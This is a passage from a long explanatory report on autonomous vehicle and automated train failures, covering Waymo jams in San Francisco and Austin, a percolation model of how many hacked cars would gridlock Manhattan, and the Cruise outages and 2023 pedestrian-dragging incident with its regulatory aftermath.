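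Smith had noticed in the pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, staff may have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. When three Waymos are stopped in a line, answering the third doesn't help until the first has moved. If one answer in ten went to a car that could not use it and had to ask again, the 70 agents in the example would settle only 63 requests a minute. After 20 minutes, 740 cars would be waiting instead of 600, and the newest would wait nearly 12 minutes. Smith calls this "spiraling delays".

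The two changes in Waymo's filing alert staff when requests are rising and notify each car that the signals are dead, but neither helps to work out which car in a jam should move first. Waymo may have dealt with part of this, since it told the March hearing that it had created a kind of triage for operational problems.

Smith also objects to where the cars wait. In the industry's standard classification, a level 4 vehicle must reach a minimal risk condition without human help, while a level 3 vehicle may rely on a person to take over. He argues that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3, whatever its maker calls it. He has campaigned for a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition, so that a company could not count just any stop as one. Cars that made fewer requests would pause this way less often, but a car that still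 needs an answer may wait for it in a live lane.

### Flat batteries after the fireworks, July 2026

Seven months after the blackout, San Francisco's Waymos jammed again, this time with the power on. About 100,000 people had come to watch the fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge on 4 July 2026. Waymo had prepared by cutting service near the waterfront and sending a representative to the city's emergency centre, according to Lautier's *Des robotaxis Waymo à court de batterie bloquent San Francisco*. Underscore SF (2026) noted that rideshare cars also had designated drop-off and pick-up points along the Presidio, the park beside the bridge.

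Dozens of Waymos still got stuck in the Presidio. Some ran out of power and had to be towed, and nobody reported an injury, according to ABC7 News' *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) counts about a dozen cars, which may include only those with dead batteries. In a letter quoted in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026), the mayor wrote that the cars had stopped in travel lanes and that the jam had trapped city shuttle buses. Entrepreneur reported that some people sat behind the robotaxis for more than three hours.

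According to SlashGear, the cause was a combination of traffic, crowds and unexpected road closures. A message about a regional blackout would have been irrelevant, and an alert about dead signals would not have gone off.

Remote staff also could not help cars whose batteries had run flat. An electric car uses power while it stands still, because its computers, sensors and air conditioning keep running. If a car has 9 kilowatt-hours left and draws 3 kilowatts (both invented figures), it is flat after three hours. The right answer from an agent might get it moving before then, but afterwards someone has to reach it through the jam and tow it, while the cars behind it use up their own charge. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that workers and local authorities, particularly the fire department, needed several hours to move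 the cars out of the way.

This is the weakness Smith described, in a different setting. Each car could be following a sensible rule, such as waiting for people to clear the road, and the whole line would still be stuck. Sam Gebler, the president of the firefighters' union, told KQED that he had seen the same pattern, with the first car in a long line unable to determine how to proceed and the others stuck behind it. An operator could reduce the risk by sending fewer cars to a large event, or only well-charged ones. In his letter, the mayor asked the state to require, among other things, that companies be able to move a stuck car out of a traffic lane immediately and tell the city where their disabled cars are. GSMinfo reported that by late 2026 his administration was using geofences, boundaries drawn on the cars' maps, to keep robotaxis away from large events.

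### A blocked ambulance in Austin, March 2026

A single robotaxi can hinder an emergency crew even without a surge of requests to remote staff. On 1 March 2026, the day before the San Francisco hearing, a gunman in downtown Austin, Texas, killed three people and injured 15. The first 911 call came at 1:58 a.m. About eight minutes later, a Waymo stopped in the middle of Nueces Street in front of an ambulance, which had to take another route, according to The Austin Chronicle.

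The car was on its way to pick up a rider. Waymo said, according to The Dallas Express, that the car had detected a road blockage and started a U-turn, then yielded when an ambulance appeared halfway through. Using their training, a police officer spoke to the company through the car's speaker system, then drove the car into a parking garage within two minutes of arriving. The ambulance service confirmed the obstruction to Axios but saw no significant effect on patient care (*Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*, 2026).

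Another incident a few minutes later and a few blocks away got less attention but is more worrying. Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances, and at Sixth and Guadalupe streets they found four or five Waymos in a line with ambulances backing up behind them. Firefighters and police waved the cars on for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light, but the cars moved only after the crews contacted remote assistance. A police lieutenant told a city committee in April that robotaxis obey traffic signals more reliably than they obey officers, and that his department had noticed this as early as July 2023.

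Waymo's changes after the blackout do not address this, because the lights were working and the remote staff had no known backlog. The cars needed to understand a person's gestures or keep out of the area. A federal regulator made much the same point in a letter that July, writing that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases". Austin expects companies to set a geofence with a radius of about 1,000 feet (300 metres) around a major emergency. Roger Patterson, a commander in the ambulance service, testified that the geofence on 1 March was "significantly smaller".

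## How many disabled cars would gridlock Manhattan: a simulated mass hack

In July 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller of Twitter and Chris Valasek of the security firm IOActive took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while Andy Greenberg, a journalist at Wired, was driving it on a highway. Greenberg had agreed to the test. The researchers were miles away and could access the car's steering, brakes and transmission, according to Fortune (2015).

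The Jeep was an ordinary production car, and Miller and Valasek estimated that the same attack could work on as many as 471,000 vehicles. Three days after Wired published its story, Jeep's maker, Fiat Chrysler, recalled roughly 1.4 million American cars and trucks, PBS reported. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017) lists 1,416,903 recalled vehicles, which were Jeep, Dodge, Chrysler and Ram models with one of two types of radio.

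The company called the recall voluntary, although Matthews (2015), in *Jeep Hack*, relayed a report that it had acted under government pressure. It did not concede that the vulnerabilities were a defect in the legal sense, and it pointed out that the attack had required extensive technical knowledge, physical access to a vehicle and a long time to write the code. This is less reassuring for a fleet, because an attacker may be able to reuse that work on every car with the same software.

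The quickest way to protect the cars was through the shared network that had exposed them. On 22 July the mobile phone carrier closed the long-range connection to all the cars, with no action needed from owners. (FCA US's *Statement* (2015) dates this to 23 July.) The corrected software, which came on a USB drive in the post or from a dealer, took longer to reach them. By the first progress report, in October 2015, 537,305 vehicles (38%) had it, and the count did not reach 1,397,612 (99%) until July 2017, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017).

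In *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (2019), four physicists considered an intruder stopping thousands of cars at once and estimated how many disabled cars would break up Manhattan's street network. Skanda Vivek, David Yanni and Peter Yunker worked at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and Jesse Silverberg worked at a company called Multiscale Systems. No large-scale vehicle hack had happened by then. The team did not claim to be cybersecurity experts and did not estimate how likely such an attack was, according to Georgia Tech's *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities* (2019).

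### Percolation and ordinary clogging

Percolation theory deals with questions such as whether a liquid can get through a porous material. The liquid gets through only when the pores form a continuous path from one side to the other, so even a material full of holes can block it.

Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2017), in *Collective behavior and emergent risks*, had already applied this idea to a highway. Traffic is the liquid, and drivers find a path by changing lanes around the stopped cars. The road is blocked when stopped cars line up across all the lanes, too close together for anyone to pass between them.

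Disabled cars stay where they stopped, so their positions alone determine whether there is a way through. The team could therefore calculate the chance of a blockage from geometry, without following each driver. Ordinary clogging, by contrast, depends on movement and time. A crowd pushing through a narrow door may jam after ten seconds or ten minutes, and may come loose when someone steps back.

In the 2017 simulations, cars that had not been disabled either travelled at about the expected speed or stood still, with little in between, as one would expect if a road is either open or shut. A second, simpler traffic model gave the same pattern, so the pattern probably doesn't depend on the details of how the simulated drivers behave.

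The 2017 paper also identified a danger in a fail-safe that security experts had proposed, in which a car disables itself if it detects an intruder. The experts had only a single car in mind. If every car had this defence, an attacker could strand thousands by setting it off, without learning to steer any of them.

### The chance that one road is blocked

The 2019 paper gives this formula for the chance P that disabled cars block a road:

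P = 1 − [1 − (s/L)^(ℓ−1) (2 − s/L)^(ℓ−1)]^((Lρ)^ℓ)

- L is the length of the road.
- ℓ is the number of lanes.
- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the number of disabled cars per kilometre in each lane, so Lρ is the number in each lane of this road.
- s is the distance along the road within which two stopped cars in adjacent lanes leave no gap for another car.

The team set s at 14 metres. If cars are 4.5 metres long, as in the 2017 paper, a driver needs about 9.5 metres between the two bumpers to weave through.

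The formula comes from the case of two stopped cars in adjacent lanes. The second closes the gap if it is within s of the first, either ahead or behind, which gives a window 2s long. On a one-kilometre road the window is 28 metres, so the chance is 2.8%. When the first car is near an end of the road, part of the window lies beyond the road, which lowers the overall chance to (s/L)(2 − s/L), or 2.78%.

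On a wider road, a barrier needs one car in every lane, each close enough to the car in the next lane. There are ℓ − 1 pairs of adjacent lanes, so the chance that a given set of cars forms a barrier is the two-lane chance raised to the power ℓ − 1. There are (Lρ)^ℓ possible sets with one car from each lane. The square brackets contain the chance that one set leaves a gap, and raising this to the outer exponent gives the chance that every set does. Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of at least one barrier.

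With six disabled cars per kilometre in each lane, a two-lane road one kilometre long has 6 × 6 = 36 possible pairs, with one car from each lane. The chance that every pair leaves a gap is 0.9722³⁶, or 36%, so the road has a 64% chance of being blocked (about 60% in the paper). A three-lane road has 216 possible sets of three, but each has less than a 0.08% chance of forming a barrier, so the road has only a 15% chance of being blocked.

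| Disabled cars per km in each lane | Two lanes | Three lanes | Four lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 64% | 15% | 3% |
| 13 | 99% | 82% | 46% |

The chances rise steeply because doubling the number of disabled cars creates four times as many pairs on a two-lane road and eight times as many sets of three on a three-lane road. The formula treats these sets as independent, although many share a car, so its results for three or more lanes are somewhat too high.

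### From one road to Manhattan

The team applied the formula to Manhattan's street map to see whether the roads left open still formed a connected network. The network broke into fragments at around 13 disabled cars per kilometre in each lane, or about 10% of the cars the streets can hold. Yanni described the fragments as small islands, where a driver might inch around a few blocks but could not cross town. The break-up also cut off access to hospitals and fire stations.

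Georgia Tech's press release gives a different headline figure, 20% of the cars on the road at rush hour. The two figures can describe the same threshold because streets are not full even at rush hour. If a full lane holds about 125 cars per kilometre and rush-hour traffic fills half of it, then 13 disabled cars per kilometre are about 10% of the lane's capacity and 20% of its traffic.

Emergency services would have trouble well before that. Disabling 10% of rush-hour cars would leave traffic across the city barely moving and too dense for an ambulance to get through quickly. If lanes are again assumed to be half full, that is about six disabled cars per kilometre in each lane, the same density as in the worked example. At that density, most two-lane roads are blocked and most three-lane roads are still open.

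In the model, disabling fewer than about 2,500 cars has little effect on the city as a whole. San Francisco's blackout area had 829 Waymos in December 2025, about a third of that number. A hacker could disable 2,500 Waymos in Manhattan only if more than half of the roughly 4,500 cars that Waymo recalled in November 2026 were driving there at once. Robotaxi fleets are still too small for this scenario, so it mostly concerns internet-connected private cars.

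Stopping 20% of the cars on the road would take a large attack. If 40% of cars are connected, Georgia Tech noted, hackers would have to stop half of the connected ones. An attack on one manufacturer could do this only if its cars made up at least a fifth of the city's traffic, even if every one were connected and vulnerable. An attack on a part that several manufacturers buy from the same supplier, or on a service they all use, could reach more cars.

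### Why the threshold is not a strict upper limit

The paper presents its estimate as an upper bound, meaning a real attack might need fewer cars. Some of its simplifications support this, but others imply that an attack might need more.

The most important assumption that makes the city look too robust is that the disabled cars are in random positions. Real traffic concentrates on certain roads, so the cars that a hacker disabled would too. Boeing and Ha (2024), in *Resilient by Design*, simulated more than 2.4 billion trips in over 8,000 urban areas and found that losing the junctions that matter most to the network severely disrupts travel. An attacker might also choose where to strike. Shah and Nagaraja (2019), in *A game-theoretic analysis of DoS attacks on driverless vehicles*, studied ten cities and concluded that attackers who exploit weak points in the road network can cripple a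 driverless fleet in most cases.

The model also leaves out intersections, where a stopped car can obstruct two streets instead of one.

The simulation overstates how many narrow streets would be blocked. It counts all one-lane roads as blocked from the start, and the formula gives the same result, since P is 1 for a single lane with any disabled car in it. In a small attack, most one-lane streets would have no disabled car. Even a street that had one might stay usable if there was a free parking space or driveway beside it.

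Drivers in the model also don't mount the kerb, though real drivers would if they were desperate enough. If this let them get past two stopped cars at least 7 metres apart, instead of 14, the chance of a blocked road would fall from 64% to 40% on two lanes and from 15% to 4% on three, with six disabled cars per kilometre in each lane. It would then take more disabled cars to gridlock the whole city. How far drivers can squeeze depends on parked cars, street furniture and pedestrians, and probably varies from block to block.

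The model also assumes that nobody tows the disabled cars away. This matters less in the first hours, because towing is slow. To use invented figures, 50 trucks that each cleared two cars an hour would need 25 hours to remove 2,500 cars, even if they could reach them. An attack that immobilized the cars for only ten minutes would be much less serious, but the model doesn't include time, so it can't distinguish that attack from a lasting one.

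The threshold of 13 cars is best read as a rough estimate for the first minutes after an attack, and it could be too high or too low. If the blockage lasted longer, a real attacker would probably need fewer cars, because traffic spills over from blocked roads into others. Yunker said the team had left out this spillover and considered only whether roads were blocked.

### What happens when the queues grow

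In *Cascading dynamic slowdowns around hacked vehicles*, a 2020 conference abstract, Vivek, Yanni and the same two colleagues next simulated traffic on grids of one-lane roads. Queues at the blocked roads soon spread to neighbouring ones, and given enough time, even a low share of hacked cars caused serious gridlock. Ordinary clogging, which the Manhattan model left out, therefore becomes important as the hours pass.

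*Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks* (Vivek, 2020) shows how gridlock spreads on a small grid with 80 roads. Each road is 200 metres long and has room for 25 queued cars, and an average trip uses five roads. One blocked road therefore cuts about 6% of trips (5 ÷ 80). Cars on those trips queue until they fill the road behind the blockage. This blocks other trips, whose cars also queue, and eventually the whole grid fills up. If 40 of the 80 roads are blocked at the start, about 90% of trips are cut before any queue forms.

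Vivek then applied the method to Boston. Yunker had suggested that cities without a large regular grid, such as Boston, might fare worse than Manhattan because they offer fewer alternative routes. Vivek used mobile phone records of trips between 7:30 and 8:30 a.m. to work out the fastest route for each trip. A tenth of the routes passed through the same junction, and almost 80% passed through at least one of the busiest 5% of junctions. When the calculation began with the most important junctions blocked, stopped cars filled half of Boston's road space in two to four hours. Blocking more than the top 5% did not speed this up.

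The Boston times are probably too short. The calculation keeps adding cars at the rush-hour rate for as long as the jam grows, but the trip data cover only one hour, and many people would stay home once they heard the news. The simulated drivers also keep to the route that would have been fastest on empty roads, whereas real drivers would look for a way around the jam. But detours can overload the side streets, so they would not necessarily prevent gridlock.

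A revised version, *Urban road network vulnerability and resilience to large-scale attacks* (Vivek and Conner, 2021), appeared in Safety Science. Vivek took part in all of these follow-ups, and no independent group seems to have repeated the Manhattan calculation. Even without a real mass hack, ordinary traffic data could help test parts of the calculation, such as how small a gap drivers will use to pass a broken-down car.

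### Why much smaller fleets can still block an ambulance

The figure of 2,500 cars is for cars scattered across the whole city. In the formula, the number of barriers depends on how close together the cars are, so a fleet of a few hundred could still be dangerous if its cars were concentrated in one area.

If 50 cars stop at random in a city with 500 kilometres of two-lane road, there is one for every 20 kilometres of lane, and the chance that they block a road anywhere in the city is about 3.5%. If the same 50 cars stop on just 5 kilometres of road, there are five per kilometre in each lane. Each kilometre then has about a 50% chance of being blocked, so two or three of the five probably are. The rest of the city has no disabled cars, and its traffic might look normal on a map.

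Robotaxis cluster because they go where the customers are, stop at the same obstacles and queue behind one another. In Austin, a line of Waymos held up ambulances even though plenty of streets elsewhere were open.

The Manhattan model also leaves out how quickly emergency crews can reach a given address. A network counts as connected if any route links its parts, even a long one, but an ambulance needs a short route right away. Losing that route may delay the ambulance by several minutes while more than 99% of the city's streets remain open. A hospital entrance or fire station driveway may have only one approach, which a single car can block.

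In San Francisco, robotaxis have disrupted emergency work with far fewer than 2,500 stopped cars. The city's emergency responders had reported at least 55 cases of interference, and the fire department later raised the count to 74, according to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). Nobody could show definitively that any of these cases had harmed a person, but they delayed crews and diverted attention from the emergency.

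An intruder with access to a small fleet could therefore do serious local harm by stopping the cars in a critical place or at a critical time. A city's emergency planners would probably learn more from the number of robotaxis within a few blocks of a hospital than from the number in the whole city.

### Twenty networks instead of one

The 2019 paper proposes compartmentalisation as a remedy. If the connected cars were divided among 20 separate networks and a hacker got into one, the chance of Manhattan's streets fragmenting would stay below 10%.

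Dividing connected cars among separate networks greatly reduces the chance that a hack blocks a road. Suppose that hacking all the cars would leave 13 disabled cars per kilometre in each lane, enough to cut parts of the city off from each other. If the cars were divided equally among 20 networks, hacking one network would leave 0.65. By the formula, the chance that a kilometre of road is blocked would fall from 99% to about 1% on two lanes, and from 82% to about 0.02% on three. The drop is so large because closing a two-lane road takes a pair of disabled cars, one in each lane, and a twentieth of the cars form only 1/400 as many pairs.

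In the percolation model, the number of blocked roads grows faster than the number of stopped cars, at least until most roads are shut. This strengthens the case for splitting a fleet across several servers. Twenty small hacks, each on a different day, would together produce about a twentieth as many barriers on two-lane roads as one large hack.

With more networks, intruders also have more targets. If each of the 20 networks independently had a 1% chance of a break-in in a given year, the chance of at least one break-in that year would be about 18%. A city would probably accept more frequent break-ins, since nearly all of them would have little effect on overall traffic.

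The effect of a hack also depends on how an operator assigns cars to networks. The convenient way is by district, with each depot or neighbourhood on its own server. A break-in would then leave the rest of the city untouched, but it could stop every connected car in one district, creating the kind of cluster that blocks ambulances. Assigning cars at random spreads the stopped ones thinly over the whole city. Random assignment is better for a mass hack, though it leaves no district entirely safe.

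Vivek suggested going further by ensuring that neighbouring cars can't be hacked at the same time. In principle this would prevent barriers altogether, because a barrier needs neighbouring cars to stop together. But cars change neighbours every few seconds, so keeping neighbours on different networks would mean switching cars between networks as they drive. The system that switched them would itself be connected to all 20 networks. Random assignment already puts 19 out of 20 pairs of neighbouring cars on different networks, so the extra protection hardly seems worth that risk.

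If all 20 networks accept updates from the same source, an attacker who takes over that source can disable every car, unless the cars check each update's digital signature and the attacker lacks the signing key. A shared mobile carrier is another possible weak point. But shared parts also help defenders. In 2015, one carrier protected all 1.4 million Fiat Chrysler vehicles from long-range attack by closing one connection. With 20 separate networks, 20 operators would have had to do the same.

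## Cruise, 2022 and 2023: lost contact, and a safe stop that dragged a pedestrian

Cutting the Fiat Chrysler cars' connection in 2015 did no harm because their drivers didn't need it. Cruise, the robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), had no drivers in its cars. When some of the cars lost contact with the company's servers in 2022, they stopped in the streets of San Francisco and blocked traffic. The following year, a Cruise car stopped after a collision, then pulled over to get out of the way, dragging a pedestrian who was underneath it.

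### Out of contact in May and June 2022

On the evening of 18 May 2022, Cruise lost contact with its entire fleet for 20 minutes, according to internal documents described in WIRED's *Cruise’s Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco* (2022). Staff could not see where the cars were or talk to the riders. The outage disabled the cars and also the system that remote operators normally used to steer a stopped car to the side of the road. A Cruise spokesperson said fallback systems had allowed the cars to pull over by themselves.

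On 28 June, nearly 60 cars stopped around the city over 90 minutes after losing contact with a server. *When Self-Driving Cars Won't Drive*, a summary of WIRED's article, reports that all of them were out of contact for the full 90 minutes, but WIRED's wording does not establish how long any one car was out. An eyewitness quoted in the San Francisco Examiner's *Cruise driverless cars blocked traffic for hours Tuesday night* (2022) saw as many as 20 cars stand for about two hours at Gough and Fulton streets. Near Golden Gate Park, Cruise cars blocked a driver named Calvin Hu in front, beside and behind. He escaped over the median kerb, but a paratransit bus was also stuck there.

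According to a Reddit post relayed by The Drive, the first Cruise employee arrived after about 20 minutes, and six or seven employees eventually moved the cars by hand. That works for 20 cars at one junction, but would take much longer for 60 cars in different places.

Nobody seems to have been hurt in either outage. The figures come from internal messages that WIRED saw. Cruise did not answer WIRED's questions about cars stopping in traffic. Both outages were probably faults, since no account mentions an intruder, but the reason the servers lost contact is unknown.

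In May a Cruise employee had warned the California Public Utilities Commission in an anonymous letter that the company lost contact with its cars "with regularity" and sometimes could recover them only by tow truck. The commission allowed Cruise to charge for rides just over two weeks after the 18 May outage. It would not tell WIRED whether it had considered the letter.

### Twelve seconds on 2 October 2023

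At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were crossing Market Street side by side. Ahead of them, a woman was walking across their lanes against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane but stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

The most detailed account is in two reviews that Cruise (2024) commissioned and filed with the state. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent examined the technical causes. Exponent relied on Cruise's data, and the public version of its review has many redactions. The timeline in Exponent's review counts from the moment the Cruise car hit the woman.

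| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph (35 km/h) without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) before the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h) |
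| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest, about 20 feet (6 metres) further on |

The woman was seriously injured. The Nissan's driver fled.

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, and that the car could have avoided hitting her only if it had begun braking as soon as she landed in its lane. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) puts more of the blame on the car. The car had tracked her for over half a minute and had sped up while she was walking across its lane, because its software predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. It then failed to treat a person standing in traffic with a car approaching as a sign of danger. Koopman is more convincing on what a robotaxi should be able to do, since its makers promise faster reactions than a human's. Exponent's comparison with human drivers is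 more relevant to fault for the first impact. Neither comparison excuses the pull-over, because Exponent itself found that an attentive driver would have felt the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

### The inference that failed

After a collision, Cruise's software chose a response based on factors including what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The response could be an emergency stop, after which the car stayed still, or an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moved out of traffic.

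The collision detection system estimated the point of impact from tracking data that the car's lidars (laser sensors) had supplied just before it. The woman was lying so close to the car that its body hid most of her from the lidars, which could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The system therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and recorded a side impact. It rated this as less severe than a frontal impact, and the set response for that rating was an outermost lane stop.

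The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software concluded that the car needed to move. With a correct map, it would presumably have stood still. In an inner lane, however, the same misjudgment would have sent it towards the kerb even with a correct map.

The software treated anything that was not a vehicle or other large object as a vulnerable road user, so it did not need to recognise the woman as a person. Cruise's engineers had therefore allowed for uncertainty about what the car had hit, but not adequately for uncertainty about the point of impact. The system inferred that point from one visible leg and then acted as programmed. Exponent found no broken sensor and no software malfunction.

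Other data could have contradicted the inference. A camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout the dragging, and the software briefly detected the legs but did not track them. The car finally stopped because her body resisted its movement, which made the wheels turn at different speeds. The software classified this as a problem with the car and ended the manoeuvre, which could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres) as the car searched for a place to stop.

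Remote staff could not have prevented any of this. The car began moving again a twentieth of a second after it stopped, and it was already pulling over when an operator in Arizona connected, within about five seconds of the impact.

### One collision, 950 driving systems

On the afternoon of 3 October, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had improved the cars' ability to detect a person underneath them or beyond the area right next to them. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided the data did not justify grounding the fleet. Vogt reportedly called the collision an "edge case".

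It was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. With one event in five million miles, the 95% range for the true rate runs from about one per 200 million miles to one per million. Vogt and West were right that one event could not show the fleet to be dangerous, but it also could not show that such an event was extremely rare. Even without a rate, they could tell that the other cars used the same collision software, and it was already clear that this software had moved a car with a person beneath it.

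The cars kept running for another three weeks. On 24 October, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect. Two days later, Cruise paused its driverless cars in every city. It then recalled 950 driving systems, all of which had the defect, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023).

The filing lists production dates from 26 October 2021 to 26 October 2023. The defect apparently went unnoticed for two years. The design containing it predated the traffic jams of 2022, so Cruise cannot have introduced it in response to them. The company spent about three weeks searching past drives and running simulations to work out when the same thing could happen again.

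### What Cruise left out of its reports

Cruise said the DMV suspended the permits partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the collision. More than 100 employees had been told about it before that day's meetings with officials. Quinn Emanuel found that staff had planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself", but poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing all of it. Staff did not bring up the dragging themselves at any of these meetings, and it was discussed at only one, where the city's transport, police and fire officials saw the whole video and could ask about it.

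Cruise also left the dragging out of the first two written crash reports it owed NHTSA, the federal regulator. Under a consent order announced in September 2024, it had to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty, and it amended four crash reports, according to NHTSA. It also had to report regularly on its operations and meet the regulator every quarter, according to Insurance Journal's *Cruise Gets More Oversight After California Robotaxi Dragging Incident* (2024).

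In November 2024, prosecutors criminally charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The company admitted to submitting the false report and agreed to pay $500,000 under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, Claims Journal (2024) reported. Such an agreement lets a company avoid trial if it keeps to the terms.

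This is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion, ten months earlier, that the evidence so far did not establish an intent to mislead. The law firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It had not interviewed the regulators, and its clients were Cruise and GM. Smith (2024) noted that the firm's report documents Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's. The admission in the criminal case deserves more weight on intent, though it concerns a written report and doesn't prove that anyone arranged for the video to fail.

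Cruise cut its workforce by 24% in December 2023. A year later GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the cost of expanding the business. Cruise had also lost its California permit and much of its leadership because of the collision, and it is hard to separate the effect of those losses from GM's commercial reasons.

### Staying put or pulling over

The 2022 outages show why a company would want its cars to pull over, because a car that stops in its lane can trap a bus or be hit from behind. But pulling over requires the car to keep driving, and after a collision it may have to do so when its perception of its surroundings is least reliable.

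Cruise used a scale to set how a car would respond to a technical malfunction. A car with a moderate malfunction would pull over. One that had partly lost its main driving functions would slow down while steering away from places such as intersections, and one that had lost them completely would stop in its lane. It was sensible for a car to do less as it lost functions, but the scale measured the condition of the car's equipment, which was working on 2 October. The error was about the woman's location, and a self-check for failed sensors would not have found it.

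The decision to pull over should depend on how likely it is that somebody is under the car. Suppose, with invented figures, that staying in the lane carries a 1% chance of a rear-end collision, pulling over removes that risk, and dragging a person does ten times as much harm as the collision would. Pulling over is then the better choice only if the chance that somebody is under the car is below 0.1%. An estimate that low would be hard to justify after an impact with something the software has just lost track of. On an expressway, if there were a 10% chance of a collision as harmful as the dragging, the threshold would rise to 10%.

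The best response therefore depends on what has gone wrong and where. A car that has only lost its connection, as the Wuhan cars probably had, should drive on to a safer place, but one that may have struck a person on a city street should stay still.

Koopman argues that the Cruise car should at least have needed approval from remote staff before it moved again. Staff may be unreachable, as on 18 May 2022, or overloaded, as Waymo's were in the San Francisco blackout. Collisions are much rarer than dark traffic lights, though, so this check would add few requests on an ordinary day. If no answer came, the car would block a lane until someone arrived, which is usually better than moving with a person underneath. Staff would also need to see under and around the car, because a wrong approval could cause the same injury.

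### What the recall left unsolved

Cruise's remedy was an update to the collision detection software, which it said would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. The company had already sent the update over the air to its test cars with human supervisors, and promised to install it in the driverless cars before they returned to service.

The recall filing does not specify whether the update made the software better at locating an impact or made the car stay put in more cases. Better location would address the failed inference. Staying put more often is easier to verify but would leave more cars standing in traffic after minor collisions. The filing also doesn't mention detection of a person under the car, which the engineers on 3 October had wanted to improve, or the prediction that let the car speed up towards a pedestrian.

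Even when a car is right to stay still, it may be on top of someone. The Cruise car came to rest with one tyre on the woman's leg. In such a case, someone must recognise the emergency, call for help and tell rescuers how to keep the car from moving while they free the person.

In August 2024 Cruise recalled 1,194 driving systems because of a separate defect that might make them brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind, according to *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024). The braking could have caused the rear-end collisions that pulling over is supposed to prevent. Cruise corrected the defect with another software update.

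## Trains in Singapore and Poland: signal faults, software locks and false stop commands

When a car brakes unexpectedly, as some of Cruise's could, the driver behind may hit it. On a railway, the signalling keeps the next train at a distance, so a train that stops without warning is usually safe. Railway engineers have relied on this for more than a century, and most signalling equipment stops trains when something goes wrong. But the signalling can fail, and an outsider may be able to imitate the stop command.

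### How signalling keeps trains apart

A metro train travelling at 80 km/h needs about 250 metres to stop if it slows by one metre per second every second, which is fairly hard braking with standing passengers aboard. A driver in a tunnel often can't see that far, so railways divide the track into sections called blocks and allow only one train in each at a time.

Newer metros use communications-based train control (CBTC), in which every train reports its position by radio and computers work out how far the train behind it may go. The protected space, which engineers in Singapore call a bubble, moves with the train. On Singapore's East-West Line, the new system lets trains run 100 seconds apart instead of 120, according to Torque (2017).

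A train that loses radio contact gets no further updates about the track ahead, so its onboard computer applies the brakes in case another train is stopped there. Some faults lead to a milder response. On Singapore's Downtown Line, two sets of signalling equipment once went out of sync. The system then slowed the trains and prevented them from running automatically between two stations, according to the Land Transport Authority (LTA), which oversees the country's railways.

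Many trains that run automatically still have a driver aboard. Of the trains in the table, only those on the Circle Line were driverless.

| Case | Who was driving | How it began |
|---|---|---|
| Circle Line, Singapore, 2016 | Nobody | Fault |
| Joo Koon station, Singapore, 2017 | Drivers were aboard, but the moving train was in automatic mode | Fault |
| Impuls trains, Poland, 2022 | Drivers | Disputed: researchers allege that the maker wrote locks into the software |
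| Radio stop commands, Poland, 2023 | Drivers | Hijack |
| Freight train brakes, United States, 2025 | Drivers | A published vulnerability, with no known attack |

### One faulty train on the Circle Line

In late August 2016, trains on the Circle Line began losing contact with the trackside signalling, which made them brake. The LTA reported about 200 lost connections between 28 August and 2 September, according to Coconuts' *A train with faulty signalling hardware was the reason behind Circle Line’s*. The trouble returned in November, and on the 2nd passengers sat in one train for at least an hour with little ventilation, according to a reader's report in Stomp's *Today's train delay*.

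According to London Reconnections' *From Rail to Road*, the engineers found nothing wrong with the affected trains or the signal transmitters. They also considered radio interference from outside the railway. On 2 November the LTA and SMRT, the company that runs the line, announced an arrangement with the mobile phone networks to help the investigation. If the faults came back, the networks would briefly switch off their signals along parts of the line.

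Three days later, three data scientists at GovTech, the government's technology agency, received SMRT's list of incidents. According to Sim, a team member, it gave the date, time and place of each incident, the train involved and its direction of travel. The first charts were little help. Do (2017) writes in *Data Science in Public Policy* that incidents happened all day and all along the line, with more at busy times and slightly more in the west.

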